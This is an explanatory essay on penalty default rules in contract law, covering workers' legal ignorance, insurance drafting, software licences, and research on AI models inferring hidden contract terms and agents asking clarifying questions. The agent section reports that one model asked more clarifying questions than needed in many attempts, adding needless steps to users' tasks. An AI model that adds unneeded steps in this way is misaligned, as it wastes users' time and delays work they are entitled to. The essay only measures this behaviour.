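Kim (1999), in *Norms, learning, and law*, repeated the survey in New York and California. The three states differ considerably in the exceptions they allow to employment at will, but the pattern of answers was remarkably similar in all of them despite these differences. This is discouraging for lawmakers who hope to change behaviour by changing a default. Workers who had lost a job before, belonged to a union or spent longer in the workforce were not significantly more accurate.

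Kim argues that workers make this mistake because they confuse the law with a norm of fairness. Common employment practices lead them to expect that a firm will not dismiss people without cause, and they take that expectation for a legal right. The law professor Cass Sunstein cites surveys by Richard Freeman and Joel Rogers in which workers made similar mistakes, such as thinking that employers could not permanently replace strikers or require anyone to do dangerous work.

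Ignorance may not be the main reason why so few workers negotiate for job security. J. Hoult Verkerke, another law professor, argued in 1995 that if it were, well-informed workers would have just-cause contracts more often than others. He expected knowledge of the law to vary between industries and occupations, but found that the share of just-cause contracts did not. Kim replied that it would not vary if other obstacles also stopped workers from bargaining, and that people in quite different jobs at a firm typically have the same dismissal terms. A worker who knows the law may also hesitate for the same reason as Rasmusen's athlete, because asking for protection against dismissal may suggest that the worker expects to need it. Teaching workers the rule might therefore not be enough to make them negotiate.

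### When people think a contract begins

Employment may be unusual because its customs are so strong. In *The Common Sense of Contract Formation*, Wilkinson-Ryan and Hoffman (2015) studied the more basic question of when a contract comes into existence. This matters because the party a penalty default would penalise usually has to speak before that moment. Under *Hadley*, for instance, the question is what both sides contemplated when they made the contract.

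Researchers asked 100 people online to read four short stories and pick the first point at which American law would recognise an enforceable contract. Each correct answer earned a bonus of 25 cents. In one story, Pam offers her old car on Facebook for about $2,000. Doug emails to say he will buy it for that price, Pam replies "Yes!", and Doug brings a cheque the next day. The contract exists once Pam replies. Most respondents thought there was no contract until Doug paid, even though they had been told in the question that emails could form one. In another story, a homeowner signs a builder's paperwork at home one evening and telephones the next morning to accept. A third of respondents correctly chose the telephone call, but most chose the private signature.

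If Doug makes the same mistake, he may think he still has a day to tell Pam that his business will stop without the car. By then, telling her will be too late to affect the damages the law makes her pay for a breach.

Believing that a contract exists also changes how people behave. In another experiment, 296 people imagined buying car insurance. Some read that they had signed a contract they could cancel within three days at no cost. Others read that their contract would begin only after a three-day wait, during which they were already insured and could leave freely. Both groups were in the same practical position, but those who thought they were under contract said they were less likely to call a rival that advertised a discount, averaging 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 5.1 for the others. A firm may therefore lose fewer customers if it points out an unwelcome term after they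 sign rather than before.

Wilkinson-Ryan and Hoffman also found that mistakes about contract formation often matter little in practice, because people take informal promises seriously even when they think the law does not. Taking promises seriously helps less with a penalty default, because a carrier that doesn't know the mill has stopped won't know to take better care of the shaft, however honourable it is.

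People also make mistakes about which terms bind them. According to *The Error Theory of Contract* (2018), many people think a contract must be signed and in writing, and that courts will enforce unlawful terms, such as a lease term that makes the tenant do maintenance that is legally the landlord's job. Someone who thinks the written terms settle everything has little reason to wonder about the default rules.

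### A default that consumers would reject

Lawmakers can also misjudge what people want. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a buyer can generally reject goods that don't match the contract exactly. Under the common law, a customer must pay for services if the work is close enough to what the contract required. Courts usually justify defaults like these as majoritarian.

In three studies, however, consumers strongly preferred the strict rule for services as well as goods. They said they had no moral or legal duty to pay for something that was not exactly what they had ordered, even when the difference was only a matter of taste and did not affect its value. Commercial buyers and sellers also seem to prefer the strict rule.

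For consumers, the rule for services looks like an accidental penalty default. A homeowner who cares about the brand of pipe in the walls has a reason to make payment expressly conditional on it. But he will do this only if he knows that the builder might otherwise fit an equally good pipe of another brand and still collect most of the price. If he thinks the law already entitles him to refuse payment, he will not add that condition.

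### Clauses that nobody reads

Lawmakers can avoid relying on consumers' legal knowledge by choosing a default that penalises the firm, so that customers can learn the legal position from the firm's disclaimer. Verkerke (2015), in *Legal ignorance and information-forcing rules*, argues that this usually fails because hardly anyone reads contracts. Firms do respond to the rule, and their forms contain an extraordinary amount of legal information, but the consumers and employees it is meant to help are the least likely to read it. Verkerke adds that many of them are right not to read it, since the burden of making everyone fully informed would outweigh the benefit.

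Kim's Missouri survey suggests how people respond when they do see such a clause. She asked again about an employer that dismisses a worker to hire somebody cheaper, but this time the personnel manual included a statement that the company "reserves the right to discharge employees at any time, for any reason". The share of respondents who thought the dismissal unlawful fell from 82% to 63%. Of the 277 people who had thought it unlawful before, 74% still did.

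Statements that sounded reassuring had more effect. Only 60 respondents knew that the employer could lawfully dismiss the worker to save money. Of these, 58% changed their minds when the manual said that the company would dismiss only for "just and sufficient cause", and 45% did so when an offer letter mentioned "permanent employment". Neither statement bound an employer in Missouri. The group is small, but its answers suggest that a vague assurance can mislead people who know the law more easily than a clear disclaimer can correct people who don't.

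Statutes that order firms to disclose information, such as the annual percentage rate on a loan, also depend on people reading it. Verkerke points out two ways these statutes differ from penalty defaults. Lawmakers can simply abolish a disclosure requirement that doesn't work, but if they abolish a penalty default they have to choose another rule to fill the gap. Disclosure statutes also tend to prescribe the wording, while a penalty default leaves the wording to each firm, so researchers have a harder time judging whether the clauses inform anybody.

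A clause that most customers ignore could still be useful. Comparison shoppers may notice a bad term and choose another firm, and a consumer group or reviewer can warn others about it. In *Read But Not Understood?*, a study of how well consumers understand homeowners' insurance, Schwarcz, Logue and Marquez Alcala (2026) argue that making terms easier to read can restrain firms even if most customers never look at them. Clear terms may also make disputes cheaper to settle. Verkerke considers such benefits but doubts whether they are enough to justify the rules. They also differ from the benefit that penalty defaults are supposed to provide, which is informing the other party to the contract.

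### Giving workers rights that employers can buy back

Sunstein, in *Switching the Default Rule* (2002), is more optimistic about penalising the better-informed party. He considers a default rule that employers need just cause to dismiss workers, which workers could agree to waive. He argues that large employers are likely to know the law, and that a sensible one would ask for a waiver rather than rely on its workers' ignorance. The request would tell workers what they were giving up. Kim also favoured a just-cause default.

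The proposal would help workers even if nobody read anything. Most of Kim's respondents already thought the law protected them from arbitrary dismissal. Under a just-cause default, they would be right unless their employer opted out, so their ignorance would harm them only in that case.

Many employers probably would opt out, perhaps with a clause in a handbook. In the Missouri survey, 43% of respondents recalled receiving a written description of the employer's dismissal policy before they accepted their last job. If written waivers reached the same share of workers, and a quarter of the mistaken ones believed what they read, roughly as in the survey, the waivers would correct only about one mistaken worker in ten before they took the job. This is a rough guess, because employers would have more reason to hand over the document early, but workers might read it less carefully than a questionnaire.

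Sunstein mentions anecdotal evidence from Michigan, where courts treated ambiguous assurances of job security as binding and employers apparently responded by telling workers clearly that they had no such security. This supports his view that employers notice changes in the law, but it is weaker evidence that workers understood the message. He concedes in a footnote that, on Kim's figures, many workers would not believe a waiver had any legal effect.

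Lawmakers could require something more noticeable than a clause. The Model Employment Termination Act of 1991, a statute proposed for states to adopt, would let a worker waive protection against unjustified dismissal only in exchange for a promise of severance pay. Even workers who never open the handbook might notice a promise of several months' pay on dismissal, which is a strong hint that the employer could dismiss them without cause.

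But an employer may not be able to buy the right back at a price it is willing to pay. Sunstein asked about 150 law students to imagine a job at a law firm with a salary of $120,000. Half said how much salary they would give up for two extra weeks of holiday, and the median answer was $6,000. The others were asked to imagine that they already had a legal right to the two weeks, and the median price they named for waiving it was $13,000. If the two weeks cost the firm $9,000, a typical student would not buy them if the law gave no right to them, or waive the right if it did.

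The endowment effect is the tendency to value something more because one already has it. An employer that makes an offer and is refused has at least told the worker about the right, but one that expects a refusal may never raise the subject.

Motorists also tended to keep the default. In New Jersey, the default car insurance policy was cheaper but excluded the right to sue, and only about 20% of drivers paid extra for it. In Pennsylvania, the default policy included a full right to sue, and about 75% of drivers kept it. Sunstein thinks people may treat a default as information about what is normal or sensible. That would be a serious problem for a penalty default, because lawmakers chose the term to be unwelcome and people would be taking it as advice.

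### What people learn from fine print

Penalty defaults aimed at firms also add to the fine print, which may affect what people believe about contracts in general. In *Contracts for Everyone*, Wilkinson-Ryan, Hoffman and Campbell (2024) surveyed thousands of Americans about their contracts at home, at work and online, and found that people's experience with contracts affects what they think contract law means.

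Much of that experience comes from accepting standard forms. A review on Jotwell, a website about legal scholarship, describes research on fine print that contradicts what a business has promised. Consumer protection law prohibits this deception, but ordinary people tend to think that the fine print binds them and should. They blame themselves for not reading it and are unlikely to complain.

A penalty default could make this worse. If firms respond as lawmakers intend, they will write clauses that take away what the default would have given customers. Customers who repeatedly see such clauses may conclude that every clause in a form is binding, and so fail to challenge those that a court would refuse to enforce. This is conjecture, but it suggests that a clause can do harm even when people notice it.

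Most of the workers in Missouri did not think a clear disclaimer made any difference, perhaps because they believed that protection against unfair dismissal was mandatory and no contract could remove it. If so, people do defer to fine print unless they think a law overrides it, but they are often wrong about when one does.

### Businesses and their lawyers

The case for penalising the better-informed party depends on firms knowing the rules. Direct evidence that they do is scarce, and most of it concerns employment. Some firms respond to contract law, as manufacturers did when they began to disclaim responsibility for consequential losses in the 1930s. But the merchant in *Severson*, who mentioned a 24% interest rate only after opening the customer's account, either didn't know Wisconsin's default or forgot it.

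The evidence on employers suggests that many do not know the rules. In footnotes to the 1995 article that Kim criticised, Verkerke reported that a significant proportion of the employers interviewed were "woefully ignorant" of the legal consequences of their employment practices. Those who offered just-cause protection seemed to know no more about the technicalities than an average employee would. In Kim's surveys, people who had been responsible for hiring and firing others were not significantly more accurate than other respondents.

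Deborah Schmedemann and Judi McLean Parks got a more favourable result when they questioned 220 business students and 46 practising lawyers. They described the group's beliefs about dismissal procedures as "fundamentally accurate". But Kim notes that the respondents were doing coursework on related topics, and that the questions assumed the employer had dismissed somebody for poor performance. The study therefore did not test whether they knew that an employer needs no reason to dismiss someone.

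A survey for Rocket Lawyer, a company that sells legal services, is an even weaker test of legal knowledge. *1 in 4 SMBs sign contracts as is* (Mine, 2026) reports that nearly a quarter of the business owners surveyed sign contracts exactly as presented. Some of them may know the law well but have no bargaining power, or think the stakes too small to argue about.

A large firm can benefit from legal knowledge that most of its staff lack. Once a lawyer has written a disclaimer, clerks can use the form for decades without understanding it. This works well when a firm can displace a default with the same clause in every contract, but badly for a shipper under the *Hadley* limit, who must notice that a particular parcel is unusually valuable and tell the carrier. The employee who hands over the parcel may know that the company's mill has stopped but not that the law limits damages, and the company's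 lawyer can't warn them without knowing about the parcel.

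## Do drafters facing a penalty write clearer terms?

If the threat of an unwelcome term makes any drafters write more clearly, it should make insurers do so. They face *contra proferentem*, the rule that courts read an ambiguous term against the party that drafted it, and they know contract law about as well as any drafter does. The policy is most of what they sell. Most American home insurers use wording close to that of the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policies for the industry and studies court decisions when it revises them.

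### Why an ambiguity counts as a gap

Insurance policies seldom omit terms. A typical policy grants broad cover, removes some of it through exclusions, and restores part of that through exceptions to the exclusions. Boardman explains that gaps appear where the words fit a loss badly. When hijackers seized a Pan American airliner in 1970, some of the relevant policies excluded "insurrection" and "civil commotion", and there were sound arguments on both sides about whether a political hijacking was either. Such ambiguity leaves a court without a clear term to apply, just as silence would. Under *contra proferentem*, the court fills the gap by making the insurer pay.

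Boardman answers each of the usual objections to calling this rule a penalty default. One is that the rule looks mandatory, because courts would ignore a clause telling them to read ambiguities in the insurer's favour. She replies that insurers can avoid any particular term the rule produces by writing more clearly, even though they can't avoid the rule itself. Another is that the rule is majoritarian. Boardman says courts look at what the insurer wants in the lawsuit and impose the opposite, rather than asking what the two sides would have agreed before the loss, when the policyholder would have had to pay for the extra cover.

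Posner objected that *contra proferentem* only interprets words the parties wrote. A 1982 Texas case, *Adrian Associates v. National Surety*, suggests that the rule goes beyond ordinary interpretation, because it can override what the parties intended. The policy excluded damage from "water below the surface of the ground", and the water had come from an underground main. The court found it ambiguous whether the phrase included water from artificial sources. It held that it had to adopt any reasonable reading the policyholder proposed, even if the insurer's reading better reflected the parties' intentions.

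*Contra proferentem* is also more plausibly a penalty default by design than *Hadley* is, since many courts say they apply it to make insurers redraft. But in a 1991 insurance case, Judge Frank Easterbrook, citing Ayres and Gertner, suggested that the rule might be meant to make insurers share what they know, yet found no sign that Wisconsin, whose law he was applying, understood it that way.

The Texas case also shows how the penalty can fail to encourage clear drafting. The exclusion didn't specify a source of water, and Boardman thinks it naturally meant water from any source. By the court's reasoning, "delivery on Tuesday" might be ambiguous because it doesn't expressly rule out Wednesday. If judges find ambiguity in clauses that are already clear, insurers gain little by writing clearly.

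### Redraft, pay or do nothing

An insurer that loses a case over an ambiguous exclusion can rewrite the exclusion so that it clearly applies, accept the ruling by writing the extra cover into the policy and charging for it, or leave the wording alone.

An insurer may keep an ambiguous phrase even though it will go on losing cases over it. Boardman argues that once courts have interpreted a phrase, it has a "settled judicial meaning", even if that isn't the meaning the insurer wanted. The insurer can then estimate what the extra cover will cost and raise premiums to match. Competitors who use the same ISO wording face the same cost, so the higher premium need not lose it any customers. New wording may need regulators' approval, and a court might find it ambiguous too. After insurers limited pollution cover to "sudden and accidental" releases, for example, more than one court held that "sudden"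 did not refer to time.

The insurer may also save money on policyholders who never sue. Suppose 100 policyholders a year each suffer a loss of 10,000 that their policy appears to exclude, although courts have held that the insurer must pay. If 10 of them sue, the insurer pays 100,000 plus legal costs. If the other 90 believe the exclusion, the insurer saves 900,000. Refusing such claims is risky because courts can award punitive damages against insurers that deny claims in bad faith, but some policyholders will read the exclusion and never make a claim for the insurer to refuse.

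In such cases, *contra proferentem* widens the knowledge gap between insurer and policyholder that it is meant to close. Before the ruling, neither side could be sure what the exclusion meant. Afterwards, the insurer knows that courts will order it to pay, but the policyholder still has a document that appears to exclude the claim.

Writing the extra cover into the policy makes the document accurate, but it may not help customers. Most people would like more cover if it were free, especially after a loss, but Boardman points out that insurers would normally already be selling cover that most customers were willing to pay for. Unless insurers have overlooked a demand, one policyholder's victory makes everyone else buy cover they would rather not have.

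She thinks courts could strengthen the incentive to redraft by saying which wording they would accept. Judges rarely do this, though they often remark that the insurer could easily have written a clearer clause. She also suggests requiring only that insurers write terms a court could understand, a more modest aim that wouldn't depend on consumers reading their policies.

### Forty years of a homeowners' policy

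Boardman suspected that unchanged wording and unwanted cover did more harm than clearer terms did good, but in 2013 nobody had counted how often insurers chose each response. Schwarcz (2021) partly answered that question in *The Role of Courts in the Evolution of Standard Form Contracts*, which studied ISO's main homeowners' policy, the HO3, from 1971 to 2010.

ISO made five major revisions in that time. Schwarcz divided each version into hundreds of terms and identified those whose substance ISO changed. He and his assistants then searched for cases, from roughly the period between revisions, in which the parties disputed the old wording. For comparison, they did the same for 50 randomly chosen unchanged terms from each revision.

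| | Altered terms | Unaltered terms |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of cases per term, depending on the revision | 1.8 to 4.5 | 0.93 to 1.88 |
| Terms with at least one case | 58% | 43% |
| Terms with at least one clear win for a policyholder | 44% | 21% |

These results fit the view that court cases push insurers to redraft. They don't prove it, because a badly written term might attract lawsuits and ISO might have changed it anyway. Insurers won almost half the cases about terms that ISO later altered, so the expense of litigating a phrase may be a reason to change it even when the insurer wins.

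Schwarcz's figures allow a rough estimate of how often insurers leave a term unchanged after losing a case over it, which he did not measure. If a revision altered a quarter of all terms, it would have changed about two in five of those with a policyholder win, compared with about one in five of the rest. Insurers would therefore have left about three in five of the terms with a policyholder win unchanged. This is only an illustration, because the proportion of terms that ISO altered varied between revisions.

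Changes to the HO3 that narrowed cover followed the most court cases, with mixed changes close behind. Terms changed only to widen cover had hardly more cases than unaltered terms. The HO3 therefore gives little support to Boardman's fear that insurers will commonly respond to litigation by writing unwanted cover into everyone's policy. Schwarcz suggests that insurers instead widen cover by keeping wording that courts have read generously, which Boardman calls a failure to respond. Both are partly right, because keeping the wording widens cover for policyholders who sue but changes nothing for those who believe the exclusion.

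The HO3 grew from 8 pages in 1971 to 24 in 2010. A longer policy is unlikely to inform someone choosing an insurer, since most consumers don't read standard forms, but Schwarcz argues that precise terms help people after a loss. State law generally requires an insurer that refuses a claim to explain why in writing and quote the relevant wording. The policyholder can then see from a clear exclusion whether the loss is covered, but could be misled by one that courts have interpreted contrary to its wording. Precise terms also help regulators and insurance agents, who can see what a revision would exclude and press for concessions.

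That scrutiny depends on having one standard form. Some large insurers now write their own homeowners' policies, and Schwarcz (2011) found that these differed radically. A substantial majority of the differences reduced cover below the industry standard, and even careful shoppers could not compare the policies. The same penalty default can therefore lead one drafter to write a balanced policy and another to write a precise one that covers less.

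### A clause for every customer

An insurer that clarifies an exclusion gives policyholders some information about their cover. The *Hadley* limit is supposed to produce information about a particular customer, and a carrier can prevent this with a standard exclusion of consequential loss, such as lost profit. In the shipping example with a cap of 20, it works like this:

1. The carrier prints a clause on every consignment note excluding any loss above 20, even if the shipper has warned it.
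2. A shipper with 100 at stake tells the clerk. The carrier would still owe only 20, so it takes no extra care.
3. The shipper's total cost is 10, as it would have been if it had said nothing, plus the cost of speaking.
4. High-loss shippers therefore keep as quiet as low-loss ones, and both accept the same clause.

The clause is a blanket opt-out. Boardman raises the possibility of a broader one, a single sentence that displaces every optional term of the Uniform Commercial Code, but she thinks it might fail if the contract provided no other way to fill the gaps.

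A carrier without a printed exclusion can wait for a shipper to disclose how much it could lose and then refuse the risk, as the carrier in *Affiliated Foods* allegedly did. The shipper gets no more protection or care in return for the information, and a carrier with market power may use it to charge more. But once refused, the shipper at least knows to buy insurance, keep a spare shaft or send a messenger.

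An exclusion need not stop shippers from identifying themselves if the carrier also sells full cover at a higher price, because those with a lot at stake will buy it. The carrier has in effect written its own penalty default, which shippers can pay to avoid. An exclusion does defeat the purpose of *Hadley* if no customer can pay to avoid it.

Such exclusions are very common in software. Dari-Mattiacci and Marotta-Wurgler, in *Learning in Consumer Standard Form Contracts*, compared the licences that 264 firms used in 2003 and 2010. The firms operated in 114 markets and ranged from well-known publishers to small companies. In 2003, 90.2% of the licences excluded consequential and similar losses, rising to 92.4% in 2010. About nine in ten also disclaimed the law's implied warranties of quality. The same clause applies to hobbyists and to buyers whose business would stop if the program failed.

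Buyers also can't tell from the exclusions which sellers expect their programs to fail, because nine in ten firms use the same clause. Sellers differed more over whether to promise that the software would work as described for a limited period. About 30% did. Such a promise might help buyers identify reliable firms, though the study didn't test this. The figures come from one industry and don't show how often carriers exclude liability.

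### What drafters learn from their own terms

Dari-Mattiacci and Marotta-Wurgler mainly wanted to know why firms change their terms. They tracked 32 terms in each licence and found that 39% of the firms changed at least one over the seven years. Their explanation is that a firm learns what some terms cost only by offering them. A firm that gives a warranty finds out how many customers claim on it, while a firm that disclaims the warranty never learns whether it could have afforded the claims.

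In a simplified version of their model, a warranty is worth 10 to buyers and costs the firm either 5 or 15 per sale, but the firm doesn't know which. If it could never learn the cost, it would offer the warranty only if the lower cost was more likely than not. Now suppose the firm can learn the cost by offering the warranty for one period, and the chance of the lower cost is 40%. It expects to lose 1 per sale in the first period. In the second, it keeps the warranty only if the cost is 5, for an expected gain of 2 per sale. Offering the warranty in the first period is therefore worthwhile overall, as it would be if the chance of the lower cost were anything above one in three.

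The licences fit this explanation. On terms where a firm would learn something from only one of the options, firms that had chosen that option in 2003 had changed it by 2010 in 7.2% of cases, compared with 3.4% for firms that had chosen the other. This difference remained after Dari-Mattiacci and Marotta-Wurgler allowed for some firms revising their licences more than others. On the remaining terms, where a firm would learn as much from one option as from the other, the rate of change was 5.2% whether or not the firm had started with the legal default.

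However, they inferred the learning from how they classified the terms. The options that a firm learns from are often the generous ones, such as giving a warranty, so sellers may have been withdrawing generous terms for other reasons. Schwarcz summarises an earlier study by Marotta-Wurgler and Robert Taylor of much the same licences, which found that changes tended to favour the seller and that firms were more likely to adopt terms that courts were willing to enforce.

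If the explanation is right, a penalty default that scares every seller into disclaiming it also keeps sellers from learning that they could have tolerated it. The study counts changes in terms but doesn't measure whether the new wording was clearer, so it can't show that buyers learned anything from a disclaimer.

### When both sides must agree

Software firms write their licences alone. A negotiated default is harder to replace, because the other side has to agree to the change. At the Tinbergen Institute in the Netherlands, Sloof, Oosterbeek and Sonnemans (2006), in *On the Importance of Default Breach Remedies*, studied this in a laboratory, with 160 students playing buyers and sellers for money. The good was worth 420 to the buyer. After the two had settled on a contract, the seller received a random outside offer of up to 699 and could usually break the contract to accept it. There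 were four possible contracts:

| Contract | Price | Compensation for breach | Seller's expected gain | Buyer's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach impossible | 364 | None needed | 234 | 56 |
| Breach very expensive | 364 | 336 | 234 | 56 |
| Buyer's lost gain repaid | 340 | 80 | 266 | 80 |
| No compensation | 140 | 0 | 234 | 56 |

The third contract is best for both parties on average. A seller who breaks it gives up 340 and pays 80, so the seller will break it only for an offer above 420, when somebody else values the good more than the buyer does.

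Each of the eight sessions used one of the four contracts as its default for all 20 rounds. In every round, a buyer or a seller proposed a contract, and if the other refused, the default applied. Buyers and sellers took turns proposing, switching every five rounds. Proposing a different contract cost nothing, and everybody knew the default.

Proposers asked for something other than the default in 74% of rounds, but pairs replaced it in only 46% (743 of 1,600). The best contract governed 84% of rounds when it was the default and 40% when it wasn't. The three inferior defaults stayed in place 44% of the time.

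Making a contract the default mostly did not lead the students to propose or accept it more often. They disagreed about which contract was best, and disagreement left the default in place. In a separate ranking, 68% of buyers but only 48% of sellers put the third contract first. Attitudes to risk explained little of this difference. Sloof and colleagues suspect that sellers wanted to avoid regret, because once the outside offer was known, some other contract would always have paid them more. They did not test this explanation.

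The experiment suggests that an unwelcome term, such as a penalty default, can remain in a contract even when both parties know about it and can remove it for free. A lawmaker could reduce the problem by letting one party displace the default alone, as a shipper can by giving notice under *Hadley*, unless the carrier has ruled that out. The experiment may exaggerate the problem, because a student who refused a proposal still had a contract, whereas negotiators who risk losing the whole deal have more reason to compromise. It also doesn't test whether an unwelcome default draws out information, because neither side had private information that the other needed.

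## How well do AI systems fill gaps in instructions, and when do they ask?

A penalty default is worth using only if nobody can get the missing information more easily, by inferring it from what the parties did say or by asking them. A court can try to infer a missing term, but it usually can't ask about it until a dispute has begun, and by then each side has a reason to give whichever answer suits it.

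AI systems also have to fill gaps, since people often give them incomplete instructions. Unlike a court, they can ask the user to clarify before acting. Researchers have recently measured how well language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, infer what users left out and ask clarifying questions.

### Predicting a hidden contract term

In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) tested whether readers could infer what the parties to real contracts had agreed on. They hid a clause and wrote a dispute that it would settle. Readers saw the rest of the contract and chose among four outcomes, so random guesses would be right 25% of the time.

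They began with three contracts from American court filings, which they chose because models were unlikely to have seen them in training:

- A rapper cancels a concert after a fall. The hidden clause gave the booking agency its commission even if the concert never took place, unless the agency's own gross negligence was the cause.
- An injured worker hires lawyers for a share of the winnings, then accepts $60,000 directly from the employer the next day. The hidden clause said that the lawyers were still owed their full share.
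- A tea company tells its bottle supplier to expect an order for 110,000 extra bottles, then refuses to take them. The hidden clause let the supplier charge for bottles it had made because of a forecast.

The human readers were 465 members of the public, 77 law students, and 48 lawyers and judges with a median of 18.5 years in practice. The public chose the right outcome 55% of the time, the students did barely better, and the lawyers reached 59%, a lead that could be due to chance. Six language models averaged 88%, ranging from 70% for GLM 5.1 to 100% for Claude Opus 4.6.

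Results varied a lot between the contracts. The public answered correctly 71% of the time on the lawyers' fee contract but only 32% on the concert contract, while the best models scored above 90% on both. On the bottle contract, the models beat the lawyers but only matched the public. Most of the lawyers who got it wrong thought the supplier could charge only for signed purchase orders, which is a sensible arrangement and probably the usual one in the industry, but not what these parties had agreed.

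A follow-up question tested whether readers understood the details of the hidden term, such as when the agency would lose its commission. About 26% of the human readers answered both questions correctly, compared with 54% for the models. For the bottle contract, the models answered the first question correctly in 84 runs but never picked the right price in the follow-up. They nearly always chose the contract price listed in the first section, although the hidden clause let the supplier charge current prices, or the cost of materials plus storage.

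The gap in the concert contract was easier to fill than a real one would be, because another section says that a cancellation does not affect the agency's right to commission. Parties who had forgotten about cancellations would not have written that. Arbel and Hoffman acknowledge that a written term may leave traces elsewhere in a contract. They point out that real gaps could also be easier to fill, because people tend to leave out the obvious terms and write down the others.

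### How much the contract itself helps

A model could also do well by knowing what contracts of that type usually contain. To check this, Arbel and Hoffman rewrote each contract to favour the other side, and accuracy fell from 88% to 60%. When they gave the models only the contract's title and the dispute, accuracy fell to 68%. Without the text, the models did no worse on the lawyers' fee and bottles cases, but their accuracy dropped almost to chance on the concert case. They estimate that about two thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about such deals, and a third from the contract's wording.

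They then collected 145 recent agreements filed with the American securities regulator and asked three models a yes-or-no question about who should win each dispute. On the disputes that models mostly got wrong without the contract, showing them the contract raised accuracy from 26% to 49%. Arbel and Hoffman take this as evidence that the text meaningfully affects the models' answers. It clearly changed some answers, but 49% is no better than chance on a yes-or-no question.

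### Ordinary terms and unusual ones

The largest test hid one clause in each of 119 commercial contracts, nearly all filed in 2025 or 2026, and offered four possible answers. The six models averaged 87%. Memory does not explain the result, because two of the models had finished training before 112 of the contracts were filed and did just as well on those. Accuracy was highest for standardised documents such as promissory notes (98%) and lowest for terms that parties tend to negotiate individually, such as promises to cover the other side's losses (61%).

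Arbel and Hoffman also had a model sort the hidden clauses by whether they followed or reversed the usual legal or market default. The six models recovered 93.6% of the clauses that followed it, but only 59.8% of those that reversed it. One clause that all six got wrong let a licensee transfer its rights to anyone without asking the licensor. Arbel and Hoffman treat the sorting as only suggestive, since experts might disagree about what is usual, but the 59.8% figure is close to the 60% they found for the rewritten contracts.

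These percentages imply that about 22 of the 119 clauses were unusual and that those clauses produced nearly three fifths of the errors.

This matters because penalty defaults are meant to bring out unusual preferences. A carrier can assume without a special rule that an ordinary shipper has an ordinary amount at stake. If the carrier's software used a routine consignment note to guess the likely losses of each customer who hadn't disclosed them, it would be right about most customers but wrong about a miller whose mill had stopped.

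Even 60% is probably too optimistic for such a customer. The parties to the unusual contracts had written out the rest of their deal, which gave the models clues, but a shipper who fills in a standard form may leave none. Arbel and Hoffman also say that their results reveal little about gaps where the parties disagreed or did not want a court to supply the term. A shipper who keeps quiet to avoid a higher price presents a similar problem, because it is trying not to leave clues.

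They conclude that the text of a contract settles more than scholars have assumed, which leaves less for defaults, penalties and policy to resolve. That seems right for ordinary terms, but what remains includes most of the cases for which Ayres and Gertner proposed penalty defaults.

The results suggest that a guess is riskier when models disagree. All six models gave the same answer on 89 of the 119 contracts, and that answer was right on 87 of them. The other 30 contracts accounted for most of the errors. A user could therefore run several models, accept their answer when they agree, and look for more information when they don't, though this would occasionally miss a clause that all the models misread in the same way.

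### Objections to the method

The experiment was partly a reply to critics of a 2024 article in which Arbel and Hoffman argued that language models could help courts interpret contracts. In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) objected that the models' answers were unreliable and that nobody had shown that those answers measured what a contract means.

Grimmelmann and colleagues' main example of unreliability was a prenuptial agreement that measured the length of a marriage up to the day either spouse filed for divorce. The wife had filed, withdrawn the filing, and filed again several years later, and millions of dollars depended on which filing counted. The model in the 2024 article favoured the second filing by more than 100 to 1. Grimmelmann and colleagues put the same question to a later version of that model, which favoured the first by more than 2 to 1.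 The preference changed again when the model phrased its answer slightly differently. When they made the question multiple choice, the model almost always picked option A, whatever option A was.

Those were much older models. In the 2026 experiment, Arbel and Hoffman shuffled the answers or balanced the position of the correct one, and models from different developers mostly agreed with one another. This agreement is good evidence that the models are reliable on ordinary terms, but weaker evidence on close questions, because the models tended to make the same mistakes. Arbel and Hoffman also reanalysed results from another critic, Jonathan Choi, who had reworded five legal questions 2,000 times each. In two of the five, rewording changed a model's verdict at most 3% of the time. In the two closest, it may have changed the verdict in 28% to 52% of cases. Arbel and Hoffman reply that human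 readers disagree with one another at least as much. That is a fair point about judges, but a litigant could still win or lose because of how a prompt was worded.

The other objection was that no experiment could show whether a model's reading was correct, because there is no independent record of what legal words mean. Researchers can avoid this problem by hiding a clause the parties wrote and checking the model's answer against it. But this method can't show what the parties would have written about a problem they never considered, or whether they would have agreed at all.

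Arbel and Hoffman also propose that parties name a model in the contract and run the draft through it before signing, to see how it would fill each gap. This could help because people often don't know the default. A party that wanted an unusual term would see that the model would fill the gap with the usual one, and could write its own term into the contract. Arbel and Hoffman accept that a party might also dislike the prediction but stay silent to avoid reopening negotiations.

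### Agents that can ask the user

Many AI systems now work as agents, carrying out a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser or a company database. An agent that misreads an instruction early on may do a lot of work on the wrong task. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent told to "list top customers", which could mean the customers who spend the most or those who order most often.

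The researchers took tasks that agents could usually complete, at least in part, and deleted one or two pieces of information from the instructions, producing 285 incomplete versions. Each agent tried every version three times without help and three times with a tool for asking a simulated user questions. The simulated user was another language model that had the missing information. It answered questions about that information and told the agent to use its own judgment about anything else.

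The table gives the results for 100 tasks that required agents to choose among many software tools. A task counts as solved if at least one of the three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Solved with complete instructions | Solved with information missing | Solved when the agent could ask | Attempts in which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 63% |
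| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

Being able to ask made up for roughly half of the loss caused by the missing information, or a little more. Poor questions may explain some of the remaining loss. Pu and colleagues had a model review the questions, and it often found several bundled into one. It also judged that GPT-5.2 asked more than it needed to in 38% of the attempts in which it asked anything.

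Agents asked much less often, and usually gained less, on other kinds of work. When repairing computer code, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of attempts and raised its success rate from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% and gained nothing, though it already solved 79% without help. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. On office tasks at a simulated company, GPT-5.2 asked in 87% of attempts, but its success rate rose by only 6.5 percentage points, about the same gain as models that asked far less. Developers have since released stronger models, so the exact rates are already dated.

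### The price of a question

Questions take the user's time and delay the work. To test whether an agent would take this into account, Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 different things about the user. They scored each attempt by the share of the task's intermediate goals it achieved. Without questions, the average was 39.3%.

| What the agent was told about the user | Questions in 300 attempts | Gain in average score (percentage points) |
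|---|---|---|
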